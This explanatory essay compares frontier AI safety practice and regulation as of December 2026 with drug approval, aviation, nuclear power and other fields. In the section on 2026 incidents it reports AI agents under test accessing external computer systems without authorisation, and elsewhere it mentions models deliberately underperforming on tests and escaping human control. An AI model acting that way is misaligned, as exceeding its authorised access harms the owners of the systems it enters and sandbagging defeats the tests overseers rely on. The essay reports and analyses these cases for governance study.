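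Vaccines for healthy people face a stricter test. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In earlier trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of about 4,600 who received a placebo. There were too few cases to show whether the vaccine was responsible. Wider use showed that it caused roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. To rule out a risk that small, companies tested each of the two main replacements on more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received the vaccine.

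The case for withdrawing RotaShield was weaker in poorer countries. Rotavirus killed a few dozen American children a year, but more than 400,000 children worldwide. For a child in a country with little medical care, the disease was far more dangerous than the vaccine. No other country adopted RotaShield after the American withdrawal, and the replacements did not become widely available until 2006 or later. Many children probably died as a result, though nobody knows how many poor countries would have bought the vaccine or how well it would have worked there.

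### Does strict approval cost lives?

The manufacturers' warning in 1962 was partly right. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade, according to Tantibanchachai. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all their drug purchases.

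Some of the missing drugs would have been useless. But if 30% of the earlier drugs were useless, as the FDA's review suggests, about 32 a year were useful, twice the later number. Other causes must have mattered, because fewer new drugs were appearing in Britain too. Henry Grabowski and colleagues calculated in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, compared with threefold in Britain. If the two countries were otherwise alike, the stricter American rules roughly halved the number of new drugs per dollar of research.

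Estimates of the lives lost are less reliable. The pharmacologist William Wardell argued in the 1970s that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that it could damage the eyes, sometimes causing blindness, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in 1975. Drugs of the same type were later shown to save lives after heart attacks, so Wardell was probably right about the benefit of such drugs, even though practolol itself proved harmful.

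Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees so the FDA could hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the law was responsible for all the harm from drugs that were submitted under it and later withdrawn.

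Faster reviews may have caused harm that this estimate does not include. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. The painkiller Vioxx, approved in 1999, shows how much harm one popular drug can do. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

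Philipson's result supports faster reviews, but it is little help in deciding whether companies should have to provide less evidence, because the 1992 law shortened the time that applications waited at the FDA and left the required trials in place. Trials can also be quick. In March 2020 British researchers began a large randomised trial of several Covid-19 treatments in ordinary hospitals. That same month the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for the disease without good evidence that it worked. By June the British trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives, and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

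## How does frontier AI practice compare with the safety norms of established fields?

A company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug, but an AI company usually decides for itself whether a new model is safe enough to release. The table breaks this difference into five questions. It describes American practice for aviation, medicine and bridges, and frontier AI practice as of December 2026.

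| Question | Aviation | Medicine | Bridges | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit on risk? | FAA | FDA, case by case | AASHTO's code, once governments adopt it | The developer |
| Who must prove safety? | Manufacturer | Drug company | Owner's engineers | The developer, under its own policy and, in the EU, by law |
| Who checks before release? | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | FDA, with ethics boards during trials | Usually the state transport department | The developer, and outside testers it invites |
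| Who must hear about failures? | FAA and NTSB | FDA | The owner and, for the worst defects, the federal government | The EU's AI Office, California and, from January 2027, New York |
| Who can order withdrawal? | FAA | FDA | The owner or the state | European Commission, since August 2026 |

Bridges are the closest of the three older fields to AI, because a state transport department often approves the design of bridges it owns. But the department's engineers work to a code that others helped write. They can also lose their licence to practise if they sign off a dangerous design, whereas nobody needs a licence to approve an AI model.

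*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compares AI practice with the rules for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies usually set the acceptable level of risk, companies had to show that they met it, and inspectors kept checking afterwards. AI companies mostly governed themselves. Part of the comparison is out of date because Behrens and Özcan treat a 2023 US executive order on AI as still in force, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. They also chose the four industries partly because each had a well-developed system for managing risk, so finding such systems there was to be expected.

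Their examples show how much established fields vary. American nuclear regulators want the chance of damage to a reactor's core kept below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is ten times stricter. In most countries, most food businesses need only register with the authorities before they start selling, and inspectors visit later. A mature field can therefore do without approval before sale. But in all four industries, an outside body chooses the standard.

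### What AI companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is the most detailed study of AI companies' own standards. It comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and scores the safety policies of 12 companies. These companies had promised to publish a policy around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others made the same promise but had not published anything.

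The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and organising the company so that someone is responsible. A policy scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored the fourth, then two more checked the results for consistency.

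Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by adopting commitments that others had already made.

All 12 companies did badly at stating how much risk they would accept, with scores from 3% to 22%. Meta scored highest, earning 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud, but only 10% for attaching probabilities to them and nothing for a fully numerical limit. OpenAI and xAI say how bad a harm must be to count as severe, but no company gives the highest probability of such a harm that it would accept. The FAA's limit for aircraft systems specifies both a type of failure and its maximum rate.

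The companies also wrote almost nothing about how they chose how much risk to accept. Eleven of the 12 scored 0% for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it mentioned outside research and information from industry forums. All 12 scored 0% for justifying departures from the levels of risk that other industries accept. Britain's HSE, by contrast, published the levels of risk it considered tolerable for nuclear power because a public inquiry told it to.

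These results matter more than the overall scores for comparing AI with older fields. In the study, consulting the public and justifying departures from other industries each count for less than 1% of the total score, so a company that did both perfectly would gain less than two points.

### What a score cannot show

A score based on published documents measures what a company says it will do, which can differ from what it does. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Conversely, a company with careful staff and a vague policy would score badly, and a zero for consultation means only that the policy doesn't mention any.

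Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a procedure, even a poor one. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit but hire an auditor who knew too little to find problems.

Different criteria would produce a different ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but on another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI took its criteria from a framework that its staff had helped write. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the policy that came third. The top score went to a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

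The scores are more useful for spotting changes. Two companies revised their policies during the study, and both revisions were vaguer in places. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but in the final August version it said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

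Google DeepMind had defined one dangerous level of ability partly as doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–24. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, and replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The researchers found no clear justification for either company's changes, although Anthropic explained its revision at length.

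An American agency that wants to relax an aviation rule must normally publish its proposal and answer the important objections, while an AI company can relax its own safety policy without doing either. The company may have good reasons for the change, and vaguer wording in a policy need not mean weaker practice.

### Limits that move with the market

AI companies use capability thresholds in place of limits on risk, but risk can rise without any gain in capability. A model becomes more dangerous if criminals find better ways to use it, much as the Key Bridge became riskier when ships grew. Ten of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored 10% or less for monitoring such changes in the outside world.

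In a 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues compared frontier AI practice with international standards at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. The group, from Oxford University, Stanford, MIT, SaferAI and eleven other organisations, listed unsolved problems without trying to solve them.

AI developers increasingly measure only a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to a baseline, but they disagree about which baseline to use. Some compare the model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or competitors' models.

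The choice of baseline can make the same model look safe or dangerous. Suppose that 2% of attempted cyberattacks would succeed without AI, 4% with a developer's previous model, 5% with a rival's current model and 5.5% with the developer's new one. The new model raises the success rate by 10% compared with the rival's model, by about 38% compared with the developer's previous model, and by 175% compared with no AI. A developer that wants to release the model has an incentive to use the comparison with the rival's.

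Established fields also use relative standards. European transport regulators use a French principle that a new system must be, overall, at least as safe as the existing ones, which stops risk from rising. But if AI developers each accept a small increase in risk over their competitors' models, they can together raise the total risk, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that nobody might notice.

Google DeepMind added a provision of this kind in its 2025 revision, and Meta's most serious threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed limits could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Aviation largely avoids this problem because the FAA applies the same limit to every manufacturer, so a manufacturer cannot ask for a higher failure rate on the grounds that a competitor's aircraft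 is worse.

### How a developer could prove safety

AI developers have begun to borrow the safety case from fields such as nuclear power. An AI safety case usually makes one of three arguments: the model cannot do serious harm, the safeguards would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to try. The first is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once models are capable of serious harm.

A safety case rests on many claims that must all be true. If ten independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, a developer would need to be about 99.9% sure of each claim. Claims about AI may also fail together. For example, if a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, every claim that relies on such tests is in doubt.

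A nuclear operator writes its own safety case and a regulator decides whether to accept it, whereas an AI developer generally both writes and judges its own. This matters because, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She suggested that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, cite Leveson's criticism and argue that safety cases cannot replace risk modelling, by which they mean tracing each path from a hazard to a harm, step by step, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. A test of a model's abilities provides only one input to those estimates. To estimate how often a model would help criminals steal money, a developer would also need to know how many criminals would use it, whom they would attack and how well the victims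 could defend themselves.

All five industries in their 2025 review combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements, but in different ways.

| Industry | Estimated probabilities | Fixed requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Thousands of accident sequences, each with its own probability | The plant must survive listed accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, even if a safety system also fails |
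| Aviation | Likelihood and severity of each hazard | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
| Cybersecurity | Expected financial loss from attacks | Severity scores for known weaknesses, largely regardless of how likely an attack is |
| Finance | The loss a bank should exceed on, say, only 5% of days | The bank must withstand a severe recession that regulators specify |
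| Submarines | Mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | Evidence that inspectors can verify, showing that the hull will stay watertight |

The US Navy's submarine safety programme is the strictest of these. It does not certify submarines based on estimated probabilities, because nobody can verify them. It also separates responsibility for design, materials and construction so that each can be checked independently.

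Touzet and colleagues think AI needs both approaches, but fixed requirements for AI are hard to write. Nuclear engineers know how a reactor works, so they can list the accidents it should survive. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for such a list, and it may find ways around a rule its developers thought had no loopholes. Some failures, such as a model escaping human control, would be too dangerous to stage as a test. The researchers therefore want more work on AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

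They go further and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. None of their five industries achieves this. For example, a reactor that passes every fixed test can still melt down in an accident the tests didn't cover. The review also does not establish how much risk modelling contributed to any industry's safety. Banks had elaborate models of their losses before the 2008 financial crisis, and many failed anyway.

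Of the five, cybersecurity probably has the most in common with AI. Attackers adapt to defences, damage can spread between connected systems, and companies often keep breaches secret, so the data are poor. Its methods are also less settled than those of aviation or nuclear power. An AI developer that copied them would be following an established field, but one with a weaker safety record than aviation's.

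The AI policies in SaferAI's study contain little of either approach. Meta and xAI had the most detailed accounts of how their models could lead to a catastrophe, but no company published probabilities for such scenarios. None scored above 10% for setting a numerical test of its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of harmful requests. No company scored above 50% for showing that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its own limits.

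The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote Stelling and colleagues' evaluation, Ziosi and colleagues' review and the study of five industries. But anyone can easily check the main finding by looking for a stated limit on risk in the companies' public policies.

### Who checks the developer's work

Outside experts often test frontier models before release, but usually on the developer's terms. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose the auditor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication. They note that financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest.

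Outside testers may also have too little access to the models they test. Many can only send a model requests and read its replies, and some studies have found that this misses risks that deeper access would reveal. Developers worry that giving testers more access could lead to leaks or theft. There is no agreement on how much access is enough, and few organisations have the expertise and computing power to use deeper access well.

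All 12 companies' policies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Seven scored 0% on involving internal auditors, who check a company's procedures independently of the managers they examine. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Such a review could confirm that Anthropic had followed its policy even if the policy wrongly treated a model as safe.

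Established fields still have conflicts of interest. Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, and Boeing's employees approved parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. But a drug company cannot sell a drug if the FDA finds the evidence too weak, and the FAA could take back the work it had delegated to Boeing. An outside AI tester who finds a serious problem can usually only report it to the developer, which decides whether to delay the release.

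Some companies have created internal bodies that could stop a release. OpenAI's board has a safety committee and can reverse management's decisions. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver both scored 90% for board oversight, while seven companies scored 0%. These arrangements can work, but the directors who would stop a release are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

### The law in December 2026

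European and American laws now give outsiders some of the information and power that companies' policies do not.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
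| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois | Audit requirement starts in 2028 | Frontier developers must undergo audits |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

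The European Commission's powers are the closest to those of an aviation regulator. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission does not approve models before release, and companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The powers are so new that it is unclear how strictly the Commission will use them.

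Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Under the code, they must decide in advance which risks they will accept, and leave a safety margin in case their tests miss something or their safeguards fail. The code requires the kind of limit that the 12 policies lacked, but each developer chooses the level.

Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The framework must cover certain subjects, but a company that writes "we will" takes on more legal risk than one that writes "we may", which gives companies a reason to promise less. A $1 million fine is also small for the largest developers.

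The rules for reporting AI incidents are narrower than aviation's. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, although it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might not qualify. Aviation depends heavily on reports of near misses and protects many of the people who submit them. Ziosi and colleagues describe public AI incident databases that rely on voluntary reports and are poorly integrated.

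The main US federal measure is the accord that President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its three requirements address gaps in the companies' practices. In SaferAI's study, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had all scored 0% for having a board committee that oversees risk, and 10% or less for outside audits. Keeping to the accord would be a change for these companies, but it can't be enforced in court.

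None of these measures requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a model, or sets a maximum probability of harm. The law has moved furthest on reporting failures to governments and, in Europe, on withdrawing products. Developers still set their own risk limits and make the first judgement of whether their models meet them.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at several companies accessed external computer systems without authorisation. Outside investigators, including the nonprofit METR, examined one of OpenAI's incidents and published their findings in August. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks that summer and announced a broader pause in September after another incident. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October because, Reuters reported, the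 model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The AI companies responded much as companies in a mature field might have. They stopped work after incidents with no reported deaths, as the FAA did when it grounded the Boeing 787 over its batteries. They let outsiders publish an account of what went wrong. They also kept a product off the market because of a bad test result, which is how drug trials are meant to work.

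The pauses also show that a written policy can be a poor guide to what a company will do. In February, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, yet it paused some training later that year, showing more caution than its policy alone would have suggested.

But the companies decided what to stop and for how long. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, whereas Boeing could not end the grounding of the 737 MAX when it felt ready. One company's pause also did not bind the others, even though agents at more than one company had done similar things. In aviation, an FAA order to repair an aircraft applies to every airline that flies that type. The investigators also needed OpenAI's cooperation, while the NTSB has a legal right to the evidence it needs.

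The incidents happened during testing and training, stages that established fields also control. A drug company must send its plan to the FDA before it first gives a drug to people, and an ethics board must approve the trial. No American regulator had to approve the AI tests, although the people whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part. California's law requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of models they use only internally, which gives outsiders some information but no say in whether a test goes ahead.

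In 2026, leading AI developers seem to be only starting to form mature safety habits. The pauses are good evidence against the view that these companies will accept any risk to stay ahead. They are weaker evidence that a less cautious company would stop, or that the same companies would stop again with a rival close behind. Surgeons abandoned heart transplants around 1970 without a government order, but by then most of their early patients had died, and each hospital could see its own results. An AI developer may have to stop because of a warning sign alone, while its product is still selling well.

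In older fields, warning signs alone seldom led to binding rules. Behrens and Özcan give the example of American dams, for which Congress passed a safety law in 1978, after several had failed that decade, including Idaho's Teton Dam in 1976. The EU and a few American states have adopted AI rules without waiting for a comparable disaster, earlier than Congress acted on steamboats, drugs or dams. So far, though, the American rules mainly require developers to publish and report information.

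## How large is the gap between AI and aviation in numbers?

AI developers do not state how much risk they accept, so anyone comparing AI with aviation has to estimate AI's risk separately. In the best-known estimate, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) put AI's risk at 4,000 times aviation's according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times according to AI experts. He also reported that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

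The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) cites a November 2025 technical report for these figures. Noetel's article does not explain how the researchers chose respondents, what exactly they asked, or how they calculated the ratios.

If the 933 people were a random sample, the margin of error on the 94% would be about 1.5 percentage points, but the wording of the question could matter much more. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying may have a death rate in mind, or may want the careful testing and independent investigations they associate with airlines. They may be thinking of a chatbot, a self-driving car or a model that could help someone build a weapon. As with the older questionnaires about risk, respondents could also agree without giving anything up.

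### Where the 4,000 comes from

Noetel compares AI's risk with aviation's toll of about 150 deaths a year. Four thousand times that is 600,000 deaths a year, which he likens to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The 600,000 is an expected value calculated from forecasts of a catastrophe that may never happen, not a recorded death toll.

He cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. These match the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2.13% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, and 12% among AI experts. Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction.

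A simple calculation from those answers comes close to both of Noetel's ratios, although his team may have used another method. It assumes 8 billion people, 75 years until 2100, and a death toll of exactly 10% in any catastrophe short of extinction.

| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe by 2100 | 1.75% | 9% |
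| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 deaths a year | About 3,900 | About 28,000 |

Using the superforecasters' figures, about two-thirds of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction, so the ratio depends mostly on a small probability that nobody can check.

The ratio depends less on the aviation figure. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports a five-year average of 198 deaths on board per year. Dividing 600,000 by 198 gives a ratio of about 3,000, and using the 394 deaths in 2025 gives about 1,500.

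If the forecasts fell tenfold, Noetel's ratios would fall to 400 and 3,000, and AI would still look far more dangerous than flying. But the standard is very strict. To match aviation's 150 deaths a year, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 700,000, even if AI caused no other deaths. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will not wipe out humanity would therefore still conclude that it is far more dangerous than aviation.

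The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million. With 590,000 expected deaths a year, each person's yearly risk from AI would be about 1 in 13,500. That is roughly 2,200 times the risk of one flight, but only 22 times the yearly risk of someone who takes 100 flights. The AI risk would also be slightly below the upper British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000, although regulators would probably be much stricter about a risk that could kill everyone at once.

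Dividing a forecast by a death toll can be reasonable. Aviation's past deaths predict its future deaths fairly well, because airlines operate nearly 40 million similar flights a year. The AI forecasts aren't based on any comparable record. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that were settled within a year or two, and months of argument between those in the tournament and the AI experts did little to narrow their disagreement. A comparison of recorded deaths would be easier to check, but it would leave out the danger that worries people most.

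A newer set of forecasts shows how much the estimates depend on the definition of a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's answers before revising their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

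In the study, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A 10% chance of a million deaths in five years means 20,000 expected deaths a year, about 130 times Noetel's aviation figure, but a $100 billion loss might involve no deaths. Many of the people who wrote the study also took part as experts, and people who study AI risk may be more inclined to think it is large.

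### How much people would give up for safety

In the Queensland survey, 80% of respondents said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lives by 20 years.

These answers are more informative than the 94% because respondents had to give something up, if only hypothetically. They also fit the results of a British poll of 1,928 adults in late 2025. In that poll, reported in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% put safety ahead of how quickly companies release AI products.

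But the delay that 80% supported would still leave AI far less safe than aviation. It would leave a 0.5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100, which means about 53,000 expected deaths a year, more than 350 times the aviation figure. If everyone answered both questions, at least 74% of respondents both expected aviation's level of safety and supported this delay. These answers are consistent because the delay was the safer of the two options, so supporting it does not mean that respondents would accept a 0.5% risk.

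The refusal of a 1% risk is harder to interpret. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, and accepting the offer gives them a 99% chance of living another 60 years and a 1% chance of dying now. Accepting raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 59.4. If they cared only about life expectancy, they should accept any risk up to one in three. In Jones's model, a risk of more than 25% was also acceptable when AI halved death rates and sped up growth.

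Some people who refused may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits. Others may have cared about humanity's survival as well as their own, or thought it wrong to risk other people's lives. Some may not have paid much attention to the number.

People find small probabilities difficult. In a 1997 study by Lisa Schwartz and colleagues, only about a fifth of the American women surveyed correctly expressed 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. In surveys about safer products, people often offer to pay about the same for a small reduction in risk as for one several times larger. But Phaedra Corso and colleagues found in 2001 that people who saw the risk as an array of dots offered to pay more for a larger reduction, roughly in proportion to its size.

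The format of a question can greatly change the answer. The organisers of the forecasting tournament also asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The median answer was a few per cent when people gave a percentage, but less than one in a million when they gave odds and were shown examples of very unlikely events for comparison.

The Queensland trade-offs used risks of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, which are easier to picture than 1 in 30 million. Researchers could test whether the size of the risk affects people's answers by offering separate groups the same benefits at a risk of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. If about half of each group refused, people would probably be objecting to any risk of catastrophe, and the 1% figure would be little evidence of how much risk they tolerate.

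### Could AI have a numerical limit?

Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should set risk thresholds now, but should not yet rely on them alone. A company might decide that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage. It would then estimate how the model could lead to that harm, and work out what level of ability would take the risk over the limit. That level would become its capability threshold, which is easier to test. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures a plant needs.

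For example, suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a terrorist attack that kills thousands. The developer estimates that 20 groups a year will attempt one, and that the model's help would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Without safeguards, the model would add about 2 percentage points, or 20 times the limit. The safeguards must therefore stop about 95% of the groups from getting help.

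The calculation turns a general wish for safety into a requirement engineers can test. But the requirement depends on the number of groups, which nobody knows. The safeguards would need to stop 80% of them if there were 5 groups, and about 99% if there were 100.

Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, especially because a general-purpose model has so many uses. A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. The researchers still consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they limit risk directly, and they see this as the main advantage. Setting a threshold in advance would also help to stop a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate, when it already wants to release the model. Under a risk threshold,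 developers could replace an outdated safeguard with a better one, whereas a rule requiring a particular safeguard might lock it in. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the threshold.

Experts, including people from nuclear power, aviation, Google DeepMind and Meta, discussed the comparison with older industries at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the OECD's summary, participants warned that limits like the FAA's are hard to set for frontier AI because it keeps changing, has little accident data and can be used for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

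The history supports that reply. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed limits on how often reactors could release radioactive material, only 11 years after Britain opened its first large nuclear power station. But Farmer's job was easier in one respect, because a power reactor has one purpose and engineers already knew something about how often pumps and valves fail.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements in late 2024. Most respondents wanted several kinds of threshold, with outsiders able to verify them and governments able to enforce them. They generally opposed letting either AI companies or governments set the thresholds alone, and they did not agree on how to justify a particular number.

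In the survey, Schuett and colleagues also asked about seven possible difficulties. They appear to list the results in order of agreement. If so, respondents agreed most that conflicts of interest are a difficulty, and least that risk thresholds from other industries don't apply to AI. Schuett and colleagues did not ask directly whether AI should have thresholds at all, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that it should. Fewer than half of the 379 people they invited took part.

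### Why misuse is hard to put a number on

Aviation's calculations work best for parts that fail at a fairly steady rate. They fit AI misuse less well, because a criminal using an AI model does something close to searching for the moment when a failure would do the most damage.

If a safeguard fails in 1 of every 10,000 harmful requests, someone who makes 10,000 varied, independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They can then publish the method that worked. It may work almost every time for anyone who copies it, in which case the original failure rate would understate the risk.

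Developers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and they replace models so often that data on mild failures soon goes out of date. An estimate of catastrophic risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

A rough limit can still be useful if a product's estimated risk is far enough above it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year and the best estimate is 1 in 100. If the estimate could be 100 times too high, the true risk might be as low as 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times the limit. The developer would have to add safeguards or explain which part of the estimate is wrong, and others could check that explanation. If the best estimate were 1 in 50,000, the same uncertainty would make the limit almost useless for deciding whether to release the model.

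### Certifying a failure rate by testing

*Bounding the Black Box*, published in April 2026, proposes certifying AI systems based on failures that testers can count. A public authority would first choose the highest acceptable failure rate, δ (delta). Testers would then run the system many times and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system would pass if that bound is no higher than δ.

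Engineers can calculate a failure rate, but how many wrongly refused loans are acceptable is a political decision that they have no special authority to make.

If δ is 1 in 1,000 and the authority wants 95% confidence, the 3/*p* rule requires about 3,000 tests without a failure. A system that fails some tests can still pass if it takes more of them, about 17,000 in total for 10 failures.

A system needs a failure rate well below δ to pass the short version reliably. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to about 74%. A developer whose system is only slightly better than the limit would need a much longer test to show it.

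Long tests are far more practical for AI than for aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. At one cent per test, the 3 billion tests needed for a limit of one in a billion would cost $30 million, which the largest developers could afford.

Checking the results would be harder. At one minute per answer, a person working full time would need about 25,000 years to judge 3 billion answers. An automated checker would be faster, but it would have to be extremely reliable, because missing even one failure among those answers would make the bound too low.

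The tests must also resemble real use. That may be feasible for a system that reads one kind of medical scan, if hospitals keep using the same equipment. It is much harder for a chatbot, because users change what they ask and attackers look for requests that the testers missed. Statistical certification therefore suits narrow systems with clear right answers better than general-purpose models, and it provides little protection against a rare catastrophe that nobody thought to test for.

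### How reliable AI agents are

Researchers have begun to measure the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that an average success rate leaves out much of what a user needs to know. An agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails a random 10%, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

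Drawing on safety-critical engineering, they proposed 12 measures in four groups.

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way, when it repeats a task |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changes in its surroundings |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
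| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm results |

They tested 14 models on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Newer models solved more tasks but were only slightly more reliable. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt. They handled technical faults fairly well, but rewording the instructions could still make them fail. The researchers kept safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but serious failure. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the results may be out of date.

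An older test shows how much repetition matters. In 2024, researchers at the software company Sierra introduced τ-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers while following a company's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor at others. Later models do much better on this kind of test.

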